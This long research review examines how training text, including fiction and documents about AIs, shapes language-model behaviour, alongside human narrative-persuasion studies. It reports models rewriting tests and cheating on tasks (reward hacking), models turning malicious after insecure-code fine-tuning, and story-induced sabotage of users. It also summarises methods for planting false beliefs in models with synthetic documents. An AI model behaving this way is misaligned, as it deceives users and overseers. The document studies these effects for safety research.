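Helpful and dismissive characters differ in many ways, including how much they talk, so the comparisons above can't isolate a single trait. Cocola and colleagues isolated one trait, the university a character is associated with. They wrote stories in which the helper has a sweatshirt or mug with a university's name on it, and varied only the name, using either an elite university, such as Yale or Cambridge, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State. The university played no part in the plot.

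When the person asking for help said they were confused, helpers from elite universities began to mention one animal and helpers from other universities another (otters or octopuses). GPT-4.1 showed the elite helpers' quirk in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' quirk in 21.7%. The elite helpers' quirk also appeared more often in every variation with other animals or a different amount of narration, but the gap ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. The gap nearly vanished (26.5% against 23.3%) when the researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 with larger adjustments at each step.

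University names also affected moral opinions. In another set of stories, one character argues either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today. GPT-4.1 sided with future generations in 55% of its answers to open questions when their advocates were linked to elite universities, and in 21% when the other side was. With universities assigned at random, it did so in 27%, close to the original model's 25%.

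The result was less clear in a test with pairs of invented charities, where training on the debates at all made a bigger difference than which universities were on which side. The original model chose the future-focused charity 16% of the time, and the version trained with randomly assigned universities chose it 69% of the time. Linking elite universities to the future raised this only to 72%, while linking them to the present lowered it to 45%.

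Cocola and colleagues conclude that the model represents the Assistant as similar to people from elite universities. That is plausible for a character who knows a lot about everything, but they infer the similarity only from the influence it is supposed to explain. The model might instead be influenced more by prestigious sources, or learn more easily from names common in its training text. They cite research by Slocum and colleagues as evidence against the prestige explanation. In that study, a source's credibility hardly affected whether a model adopted the source's claims, but the study didn't set two sources against each other.

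### Bad advice and the characters behind it

Under the persona selection account, Marks and colleagues predict a training example's effect by asking what sort of character would give the answer it contains. Training on the example should then make the Assistant more like that character, including in ways the example doesn't show.

The best-known evidence that Marks and colleagues cite is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who slips security holes into someone's program is more likely than others to be malicious, so the training shifts the Assistant towards malice in general.

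A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay by Marks and colleagues objected that its account could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not evil, so the account would also have seemed to fit a model that stayed friendly.

Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that 1% of programmers are malicious and leave a hole in half of their programs, while the rest do so in 10%. After one insecure program, the probability that its author is malicious is

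(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 5%

The probability that a programmer is malicious is 56% after three insecure programs in a row, and after 6,000 it is practically certain. But if even a few well-meaning programmers *always* leave security holes, the probability never gets that high. Marks and colleagues reply that the holes in this dataset look deliberate, which would rule out most careless programmers. The commenter disputes this, and is right that a prediction made in advance would be more convincing.

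Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect isn't specific to code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding a model for wrong answers in reinforcement learning had a similar effect.

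They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns called features. They searched its 2.1 million features for those that became more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened these one at a time to see which affected the model's behaviour. To interpret the ten most influential features, they looked at which texts activated each one most. The table describes six of these features.

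| Feature | Texts that activate it most strongly |
|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Speech by morally questionable characters |
| Sarcastic advice | Long satirical passages of bad advice |
| Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic remarks in reported speech |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic lines by fictional characters |
| Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction based on popular series |
| Understatement | Fiction that plays down what happens |

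The toxic persona feature had the most control over misalignment. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the badly trained versions made them less malicious. Bad training also weakens other features. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that the feature that lost the most activity responds to explanatory web pages and to the start of the Assistant's replies. Restoring that feature's activity brought the misalignment rate below 1%.

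At least four of the ten features respond mainly to fiction, but that is not enough to blame novels and fan fiction for the Assistant's bad behaviour. The texts that activate a feature most strongly show what it responds to, not where the model learned it, and Wang and colleagues searched a public collection of web text, not GPT-4o's own training data. Other features in the top ten respond to satire and scathing reviews, and a "morally questionable character" can be a real person. To find out what fiction contributes, someone would have to remove it from pretraining and repeat the experiment.

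The change is also easy to reverse, since training on a further 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment. A badly trained model also answers some questions much worse than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the bad training helps to predict how well aligned its answer will be afterwards. This fits the idea that bad advice amplifies something the model already contains.

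### A problem for persona selection

In these experiments, the Assistant gives the bad answers during training. In the *Story Imprinting* experiments, it only writes a story in which someone else gives them. Under the persona selection account, this difference should matter. Marks and colleagues write that praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, while praising the child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting. They use this analogy to explain why training on insecure code does not cause broad misalignment when the user explicitly asks for insecure code.

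Writing about a treacherous adviser is much closer to the school play. If an Assistant writes such a story on request, the natural conclusion is that it writes stories, but the Assistant became treacherous too. Cocola and colleagues add that many of the quirks it adopted are arbitrary. It is hard to believe that pretraining had already produced a helpful persona who talks about bees whenever someone forbids something, and that training then selected it.

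The account can probably explain these results. The stories may have taught the model that helpful people in general turn on anyone who insults them, and the Assistant is a helpful person. In terms of the mixture formula, training would then have changed what a persona does without changing which persona appears. This fits the observation that the Assistant usually still described itself as an AI and stayed on topic while giving harmful advice. However, asking what sort of character would write a reply is then no longer enough to predict what training will do. One also has to ask which characters appear in the reply and how much they have in common with the Assistant.

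### Affinity and identification compared

The affinity effect closely resembles identification. Boys copied men, Brazilian women seem to have followed characters of about their own age, and the Assistant picks up the behavior of helpful advisers. Bandura's distinction between learning and performance also has a counterpart in the Assistant. The children who saw the attacker punished had learned the attack without showing it, and the Assistant had learned the dismissive helper's quirk but rarely showed it without the right system prompt.

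The cause may still be quite different in people and models. A viewer who identifies with a character shares that character's point of view or wants to be like them. Cocola and colleagues offer an explanation for models that requires neither. Training on a story in which a friendly helper is insulted and responds with sabotage makes sabotage a more likely continuation of the model's internal state at that point. When a user insults the Assistant, the model enters a similar state, so sabotage becomes more likely there too. A dismissive system prompt changes the state and therefore which characters' behaviour carries over, whereas a boy in Bandura's laboratory could not so easily have changed whom he resembled.

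Under this explanation, a character's conduct and role could matter more than whether it is a human or an AI. In preliminary experiments, Cocola and colleagues found that stories about AIs did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans. If this holds up, a developer who checks training text only for stories about treacherous AIs would miss stories about treacherous doctors and financial advisers that could also influence the Assistant.

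Bandura's four processes (attention, retention, reproduction and motivation) also apply unevenly to language models. Attention varies between viewers, but a model in pretraining has to predict every passage. For retention, the model stores what it learns in its parameters, and for reproduction, it can already write almost any behaviour that text can describe. Motivation is the hardest to match with anything in a model. Children copied an attacker less after seeing him punished, but nobody seems to have tested whether a story's ending has this effect on a model.

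Punishing a character for sabotage at the end of a story may not make a language model less likely to imitate the sabotage. A model predicts each word only from the words before it, so a punishment in the last paragraph does not change what the model learns from predicting the sabotage in the middle. The ending could still matter if the model learns from it that sabotage leads to trouble and this affects the Assistant's choices. Researchers could test this with three versions of the sabotage stories, in which the helper ends up praised, ends up disgraced, or has a reputation for treachery from the first line. If only the third version reduces sabotage by the Assistant, the order of events matters more than the moral of the story.

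## Whether knowing that a text is fiction limits its influence

In the *Story Imprinting* experiments, the Assistant wrote stories on request, so the text was openly fictional, but the characters' habits still carried over to its ordinary conversations. Psychologists who study narrative persuasion, the effect of stories on beliefs and attitudes, have found that knowing a story is invented often protects human readers less than one would expect.

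### Transportation into a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, define transportation as absorption in a story, when a reader's attention, mental images and feelings all focus on its events. They expected absorbed readers to argue less with what the story implies. Vivid events may also feel like personal experience, and readers may come to care about the characters and so adopt their views.

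They measured transportation with 15 statements that students rated from 1 to 7, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". The students read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The students then answered questions about how common stabbings are, whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised, and whether people get what they deserve. The story implies answers to these questions but doesn't state them.

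Across three experiments with 440 students, the more absorbed readers gave answers that fitted the story better. In one experiment, readers also circled passages that seemed false to them, and the more absorbed half circled about four each, compared with about eleven for the others. These are correlations, and people who already fear violence might find the story's murder more absorbing. However, when Green and Brock measured the beliefs of 50 students weeks in advance, those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became.

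A fourth experiment tested whether transportation causes belief change, using a gentler story about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on the ice but refuse to harm each other. Half of the readers had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader. This lowered the average transportation score from 63.8 to 59.0, and average agreement with the story's values of loyalty and friendship from 4.86 to 4.65 on a seven-point scale. People who had not read the story averaged 4.50 on agreement, so the distraction removed more than half of the story's effect. The distracted readers also remembered the story slightly less well. The difference in beliefs was no longer significant after adjusting for scores on a recall test, but it remained significant after adjusting for another measure of comprehension.

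### Fact, fiction or dream

Green and Brock told some readers of the murder story that it was a newspaper report and others that it came from a fiction magazine. In one experiment, they told a third group that it was a doctor's dream. Overall, the labels did not significantly affect transportation or beliefs.

One possible reason is that many readers forgot the label. In each experiment with the murder story, about a third of readers couldn't say correctly afterwards whether it was true, even when the label was printed on every page. The most common mistake was to take fiction for fact. Green and Brock suggest that vivid details make the memory of a story resemble that of a real event.

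Among readers who remembered the label, the results were mixed. In the second experiment, those who knew the story was presented as true favoured restricting psychiatric patients more than those who knew it was presented as fiction (95.7 against 84.5 out of 120). The third experiment leaned the same way, but in the first, the fiction readers thought violence was more common than the nonfiction readers did. People who remember a label may differ in other ways from people who forget it, so these comparisons lose the benefit of random assignment.

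Green and Brock made readers of the story about the boy and his dog confirm its label before they started. Only 11 of 165 later got the label wrong, yet it still had no significant effect, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. But the experiment was too small to show that labels are irrelevant. By a rough calculation, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the fiction label cut the story's influence by about 70%. If the label had halved the influence, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

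It also isn't clear that a fiction label should have changed these beliefs. The label means that the boy and the dog never existed, but a reader can accept that and still find the story's view of loyalty convincing. A better test uses factual claims, which a reader has no good reason to accept from a novel.

### False facts in stories

In 2003, Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had people read short stories containing true and false claims, then take a general knowledge test. Readers gave some of the false claims as answers, and reading the stories made them more likely to believe they had known these claims before the experiment. In 2006, Marsh and Lisa Fazio found that warning readers about errors in the stories did not reduce this effect.

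Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested how long such effects last. Most of their 81 participants read a 19-page kidnapping story in which characters made 16 factual claims, half of them false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The rest read an unrelated story. Participants then rated their agreement with the true version of each claim on a nine-point scale. The false claims lowered agreement by 0.34 points among participants tested immediately and by 0.61 points among those tested two weeks later. Participants who enjoy thinking hard were no less influenced than others.

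Psychologists call this growth a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that readers at first discount a claim because it comes from an unreliable source, then forget the source sooner than the claim. Appel and Richter point out that readers in the work by Marsh and colleagues could usually tell, shortly after reading a story, which facts came from it, but were less accurate a week later.

The evidence for growth is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each time point had a different group of only 29 readers of the kidnapping story. The increase from 0.34 to 0.61 has a standard error of about 0.18, so it could easily be due to chance. The statistically significant result was for the gap between true and false claims, which widened partly because agreement with the true ones rose a little. Appel and Richter also did not check whether readers had forgotten the source. They suggest reminding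 readers of the source before the test, which should remove the growth if forgetting causes it.

### How much stories persuade

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined studies that compared people who had encountered a story with people who had not. A newer meta-analysis, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), covers 77 experiments with film, television and radio, with 24,380 people in total. It reports differences measured in standard deviations, which the table converts to approximate correlations.

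| Outcome | r in Braddock and Dillard | Approximate r in Rahmani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Attitudes | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Intentions | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Behaviour | 0.23 | 0.10 |

These are typical sizes for media effects. The 0.23 for behaviour comes from only five studies, so the lower figure is probably more reliable. Rahmani and colleagues found little sign of publication bias, but effects tended to be larger in laboratory and online experiments than in field experiments, where people encounter the story in more natural settings. An older meta-analysis of 25 health studies, *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, found an average effect of only 0.063 and no significant effect for printed stories.

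Braddock and Dillard also compared fictional with true stories and got mixed results. Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference between programmes made to entertain and programmes made to persuade. They also found effects of similar size immediately and after a delay, which suggests that persuasion by stories lasts, but not that it grows.

Whether stories persuade better than plain information is less certain. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, found that a single story had a stronger effect on attitudes and intentions than a non-narrative message, both immediately and later. But Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference in 14 direct comparisons. Much of the influence of stories may come from people choosing to watch them.

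Years of fiction may have a different effect from one murder story. In *Fictional Narratives Cultivate Just-World Beliefs* (2008), Markus Appel reported that people who watched more fiction on television believed more strongly that the world is just, whereas more television viewing overall was associated with a belief that it is mean and dangerous. The first finding fits how television fiction usually treats villains, most of whom get caught. But as with other cultivation research, people who already believe the world is just may prefer stories that show it that way.

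The best-known claim about fiction, that reading a few pages of literary fiction improves people's understanding of other minds, has not held up well. David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported this effect in *Science* in 2013. In their experiments, people who read literary fiction did better on tests such as judging emotions from photographs of eyes than people who read popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing. In 2016, Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues repeated the comparison with 792 people and found no such advantage. Kidd and Castano blamed differences in method, but a large project that repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* also failed to reproduce their result in 2018. A meta-analysis of 14 experiments by David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir, published that year, found a small average benefit from reading fiction, about 0.15 standard deviations. So there is little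 reason to expect a few pages of literary fiction to noticeably improve anyone's social understanding.

### Planting facts in a model

Training a language model on false claims can test whether it discounts unreliable text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) generated 40,000 synthetic documents for each of 24 false claims. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. The documents imitated news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

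They say that a model believes a claim to the extent that it treats the claim like something it learned in pretraining. To test this, they checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally in the same way as true statements. The related tasks for the cake model included writing code for a smart oven and estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.

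Most of the planted claims passed the tests. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false, and that it should answer from common sense, lowered its belief only slightly. Belief in claims that contradicted basic science was less robust. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Planting worked better for false claims to which the original model assigned a higher probability.

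When a claim was in the prompt instead, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. A model apparently accepts text in its prompt less fully than text it was trained on.

Slocum and colleagues also varied how credible the documents looked. Attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with each other mattered more. None of this tests a fiction label, because even the documents with invented sources presented the claim as true.

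### Training text marked as false

In one 2026 experiment on explicit labels, Harry Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 10,000 documents claiming that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Warnings at the start and end of each document stated emphatically that none of it had happened. After training, the models still treated the claim as true. The researchers call this effect Negation Neglect. When the same kind of document and warning appeared in a prompt instead, models readily treated the claim as false.

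Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on four sets of false claims. After training on labelled documents, the model identified the claims as fictional in 0% to 22% of its answers, depending on the set. After training on the same documents without labels, the range was 1% to 30%, so the labels gave no visible protection.

The penalty used in training helps to explain why. For a document with words w₁, w₂ and so on that follow a label L, the penalty is

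−Σ log P(wₜ | L, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The label is part of the context for every word, so the model could learn that documents with this label describe Sheeran as the winner. But it could also learn that Sheeran actually won, and predict the documents just as well. If all the documents about the race carry the label, training on them doesn't favour the first lesson over the second. When a user then asks who won, the prompt has no label, and a model that learned the second lesson falsely answers that Sheeran did. Mayne and colleagues found that a solution consistent with the label exists but is unstable, and that further training eventually moves the model away from it.

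Penman got much better results by changing the training instead of the text. A copy of the model first answered questions about some documents while a prompt told it that they were fictional. Penman then trained a small additional network called Goggles to alter the parameter updates a second copy received from the same documents, unlabelled, so that it would give the same answers without the prompt. The training also included unrelated questions to keep the second copy from calling everything fictional. Penman then froze Goggles and used it to train fresh copies of the model. These copies identified the claims as fictional in 76% to 94% of answers, including on documents Goggles had not been trained on. This shows that a model can store a claim together with its fictional status, even though ordinary fine-tuning on labelled text usually doesn't achieve this.

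### When a model learns to use a label

Ordinary training can teach a model to take account of a label if the label helps it predict other text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this with made-up names for famous people. One training text might state that "xyz" means Cleopatra, and another might ask what xyz did and give the answer "Queen". Each definition began with one of two random strings as its label, one for definitions that matched the answers and the other for those that didn't.

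The researchers then trained the model on new definitions without any questions. It learned more from definitions with the reliable string, although the strings' only meaning came from the earlier training. The difference was small but consistent over 20 training runs, and it grew when the string was more reliable. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. When asked directly whom a name referred to, the model did even better on definitions with a string it had never seen before, and this result remains unexplained.

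This experiment, unlike the one with the labelled Sheeran documents, included other text that the model could predict better by taking the label into account. The lack of such text may also explain why credentials made no difference for Slocum and colleagues. All of their documents agreed on the false claim, so the model was never trained on a good source that contradicted a bad one.

Pretraining should give a model some reason to treat claims in fiction differently from factual claims. A claim in an encyclopedia helps the model predict news reports and textbooks, while a claim in a novel mostly helps it predict the rest of the novel and what people write about it. The larger and more varied the training data, the more reason the model has to treat the two differently. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one invented event is a much harsher test of whether a model separates fiction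 from fact, so the results probably overstate how readily a model would treat the claims in a single novel as true.

### Why readers and models may fail for different reasons

Readers and models can both absorb a claim from a text that is clearly labeled as fiction, but the causes may differ. A reader may understand the label but later forget where the claim came from, or may be too engrossed in the story to question it. A model doesn't forget in this way, because its parameters stay fixed once training ends. Training rewards it for predicting the content, and it learns to tie the claim to the label only if doing so improves its predictions.

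The two explanations predict different responses to a reminder of the source. A reminder restores the missing information for a reader who has forgotten the source, and in Shrum's research it reduced television's effect on people's estimates. It should help less if a model never connected the claim with its label. Telling Slocum's models that they had been trained on something false had only a slight effect, which fits this prediction. But the comparison is loose, because those models were trained on tens of thousands of documents that supported the claim, and none were marked as fiction.

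A fiction label may matter even less for behaviour than for facts. Labelling a story about a treacherous robot as fiction indicates that the robot never existed, but not how an AI assistant should act. Even a label that addresses conduct directly may not be enough. Mayne and colleagues trained a model on examples of misbehaviour that were explicitly marked as forbidden, and it adopted the behaviour almost as often as a model trained on the same examples without the marking. This could also help developers, since a story about a well-behaved AI may influence the Assistant even if it is labelled as fiction.

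## Pretraining experiments on text about AI

If a story about a well-behaved AI can influence the Assistant, a story about a treacherous one might too, and ordinary training data contains plenty of those. In March 2025, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment. In this scenario, a model learns from its training text that AIs deceive people or resist being switched off. When developers then tell the model that it is an AI, it behaves the way it expects an AI to behave.

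The hypothesis combines two mechanisms from media research. The model learns to associate a group with certain traits, as viewers do in cultivation theory. It then acts as a member of that group, much as viewers copy characters of their own age or sex. The hypothesis also applies to text that isn't a story. A model would learn the same thing from a research paper predicting that advanced AIs will deceive their developers as from a film in which one does, so AI safety researchers may be adding to the problem they warn about. Turner proposes changing the training data rather than stopping people from writing such papers.

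In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner still called the idea "pretty hypothetical". Such behaviour could also come from sources other than text about AI. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and a capable model could infer this without being trained on text about it.

### Documents about a cheating Claude

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by rewriting the test that grades a program. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether models reward hack more after training on text about reward hacking. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one describing Claude as driven to maximise reward and often cheating, and the other describing it as never cheating.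 The documents discuss reward hacking but contain no examples of it.

The researchers trained several of Anthropic's pretrained models on one of the two sets of documents, then gave them tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a glowing technical review of a phone. The largest model cheated in 4.7% of cases before this training. The rate rose to 9.1% in the version trained on documents about a cheating Claude and fell to 3.5% in the version trained on documents about an honest one. Results for Claude Haiku were similar (4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%), but in each of two other models, one of these two changes did not appear.

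Another model judged what counted as cheating, and some of its criteria were vague, such as whether a text used "overly complex or pretentious language". Rewriting the test code is a much clearer case of cheating. Haiku attempted it in 0.09% of coding tasks after training on the documents about cheating, compared with 0.02% without them. Realistic post-training reduced this to about zero and left only weak traces of the milder effects. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They also trained three times on each of two large sets of text, one of 92 million tokens and the other of 150 million.

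Text that demonstrates a behaviour probably has more influence than text that only describes it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a charter of seven rules for AIs that dispatch trading ships. Their midtraining documents covered all seven rules, but their later fine-tuning examples required only five. On the other two rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed models following these two rules with documents that only described that behaviour. Stories mostly show what characters do, so this is a reason to expect a film script to influence a model more than an essay would.

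### Four versions of one model

Hu and colleagues trained models on additional text after pretraining, whereas Tice and colleagues varied the text used during pretraining. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They presented the results in 2026 at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

The researchers trained the first version on ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of 685 terms to remove most text about AI. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "large language models", excluded a document on their own. Others excluded a document only in combination, such as a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and the researchers replaced the removed text by repeating some of what remained.

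The other two versions trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AIs in these documents behave badly in one version and well in the other. The documents are written as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, passages of science fiction and film summaries, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. In one film summary, an AI called Lumen designs its own successors and decides to pass on good values to them instead of seeking ever greater power.

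The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own. The action that developers don't want always offers the AI some advantage. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents describe similar situations. It based the other 1,503 on a textbook, and the researchers made no documents to match them. Each prompt told the model that it was an AI. The table shows how often each version, before any post-training, chose the unwanted action.

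| Training text about AI | Questions matched to the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The second row supports Turner's hypothesis most directly, because it concerns text that people wrote. The third row is weaker support, since the added documents didn't change the results on the held-out questions. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, even though all the ordinary text about bad ones remained in the training data. Removing that text as well lowered the rates only slightly further, to 4% on both sets. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on filtered text has learned little about how an AI should act when the stakes are high, whereas the added documents show an AI considering the harmful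 option and rejecting it.

The unfiltered version's 45% is close to the 50% that random guessing would score. This version also had the strongest habit of choosing an answer by its position, which pushes the score towards 50% because the researchers presented the options in both orders, but the habit was too weak to change the score much. On most prompts, the base models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. If the unfiltered version picked the first option automatically in 20% of cases, bringing its total for that option to about 60%, its score in the remaining cases would be (0.45 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8, or 44%.

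Guessing is harder to rule out. The finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 15% without any of these documents, and GPT-5.2 scored under 1% when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, so the rate probably depends partly on how well a model recognises the acceptable answer. But guessing alone doesn't explain the results, because the version that knew least about AI should then have scored closer to 50% than the unfiltered version did.

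### Comparison with human media effects

For two conditions with equal numbers of answers, a difference between two rates converts to a correlation as follows:

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2 × √(p̄ × (1 − p̄)))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. For 45% against 31%, the average is 38% and r is 0.14 / (2 × √(0.38 × 0.62)), or about 0.14. For 45% against 9%, r is about 0.41. For the rise from 45% to 51%, r is about 0.06.

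Removing text about AI thus had an effect within the usual range for human media effects (0.10 to 0.20), and adding documents about well-behaved AIs had an effect at least twice as large. The comparison with human studies is loose because the units here are answers to single questions rather than people, and each condition has essentially one model.

The correlation could be very different with whole models as the units. If the researchers trained each version ten times and its rate never changed, the training text would predict a model's rate perfectly, and r would be 1. If the rates varied widely between runs, r could be much lower than 0.41. Tice and colleagues could not afford repeated runs, so the variation is unknown.

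The exposure was also far more targeted than anything in media research. Each matched question had about 2,800 documents on the desired behaviour, totalling roughly two million tokens, or about fifteen novels' worth of text. The nearest human equivalent would be reading that many articles and stories about one dilemma, then taking a test on it. By contrast, violent games do not show players the noise blasts that researchers later count as aggression.

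### Stories and other text about AI

The blocklist mostly removed technical documents, articles and online essays, on subjects that included software, ecology and military affairs, so these results can't be attributed to science fiction alone. Only 32 of its 685 terms name fictional AIs. One excluded news report covered a public discussion of military ethics and mentioned a robot that finds landmines. Another excluded text was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course before the guest brought up genocidal conflict between intelligent species. The fall from 45% to 31% could come from removing the novels, the safety research, the news or some mixture.

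The synthetic documents don't separate these sources either, because they combine science fiction and film summaries with papers and news. In a smaller experiment, Tice and colleagues tested fiction by itself, but only during midtraining. One collection contained 5,219 public-domain works rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. Another contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a new token added to the model's vocabulary.

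Both collections did much less to lower misalignment than the mixed documents, although the rewritten classics contained 881 million tokens and the mixed documents only about 500 million. When the researchers told the model that it was the virtuous being from the stories, it chose the unwanted action less often than the unfiltered version did. But the models in this experiment had also trained on filtered text, which could account for some of the improvement.

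This seems to go against the expectation that stories would have more influence than other text because they demonstrate behaviour. Tice and colleagues offer several explanations. A rewritten classic averages about 169,000 tokens, most of them about plot, scenery and other characters, while a mixed document averages about 740 and focuses on the AI's decision. The AI companions also rarely face the kind of high-stakes choice the test asks about. The result therefore shows that gentle stories about nice AIs did little for this test, but not that fiction in general has little influence. In *Story Imprinting*, short stories did change the Assistant, and their scenes of people giving advice were much closer to the situations in the test.

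A fairer comparison would use two sets of documents with the same scenarios, length and choices, one written as fiction and the other as reports. The existing synthetic documents include both kinds, so researchers could start by training separate models on each.

Another doubt is that a model could do well by learning which sort of answer belongs to which situation, because the researchers generated the documents from test questions. The drop from 40% to 6% on held-out questions shows that the model learned more than particular answers. Some doubt remains because a single model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and many acceptable answers involve reporting something to the developers or accepting human control. A model that had merely learned to prefer such answers would pass. These small models could not do the longer tasks that might reveal whether they also act this way.

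### Whether content or timing matters

Post-training reduced the differences but did not erase them. Tice and colleagues gave every version the same 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, with no reinforcement learning. They then told each version to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The unfiltered version chose the unwanted action on 34% of the matched questions, the filtered one on 28%, and the one with documents about well-behaved AIs on 9%. Converted to r, the filter's effect had shrunk to about 0.06 and the documents' effect to about 0.30.

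This persistence might be due to the early training, if what a model learns at the start of pretraining is harder to overwrite. Or it might be due to the content of the documents, in which case the same documents would work just as well at the end. To compare these explanations, Tice and colleagues trained further versions that received the documents only in midtraining or only in the last 1% of training before post-training. These versions received about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The table gives rates on the matched questions. The rates after post-training were measured without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

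| When the documents appeared | Well-behaved AIs, before post-training | After | Badly behaved AIs, before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| Last 1% only | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

For the good documents, the figures mostly support the content explanation. Adding them in the last 1% worked nearly as well after post-training as spreading ten times as many throughout (15% against 13%). The 24% for midtraining fits neither explanation well, because those documents were added later than those in the row above and earlier than those in the last row. Variation between training runs may be responsible.

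The documents about badly behaved AIs had a stranger effect, which depended on when they were used in training. A model trained on them late remained more misaligned than the unfiltered version after post-training, as Turner's hypothesis predicts, but a model trained on them throughout ended up *less* misaligned (27% against 35% for the unfiltered version). Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned clearly what bad behaviour is may be easier to train out of it, and they cite similar findings on toxic text. They have no explanation for why the misalignment rate of the model trained on these documents throughout fell sharply at the start of midtraining, even though the share of the documents stayed the same.

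*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tests timing more cleanly, using models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers had another model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the training documents, judging each document by a written set of values. One version was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only at the end. The version with comments throughout followed the values more faithfully and made better choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Its advantage on the dilemmas was about 19 percentage points, up from about 4 in smaller models with less training. The version with late comments hardly improved on the dilemmas, but the late comments were enough to make it resist attempts to trick it into helping with harmful requests.

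Timing can therefore matter even when the content is identical. A model may be able to learn how to answer a particular kind of question late in training but need longer to absorb values it can apply to new situations, which would reconcile the two studies. This explanation is only a guess, because the comments were neither stories nor descriptions of AIs, and their benefits shrank when the post-training examples used a different voice.

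Tice and colleagues also tested whether unrelated training would undo the effects. They trained the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, and the misalignment rates stayed about the same. An early draft had reported that some versions returned to their rates from before post-training, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers used more data.

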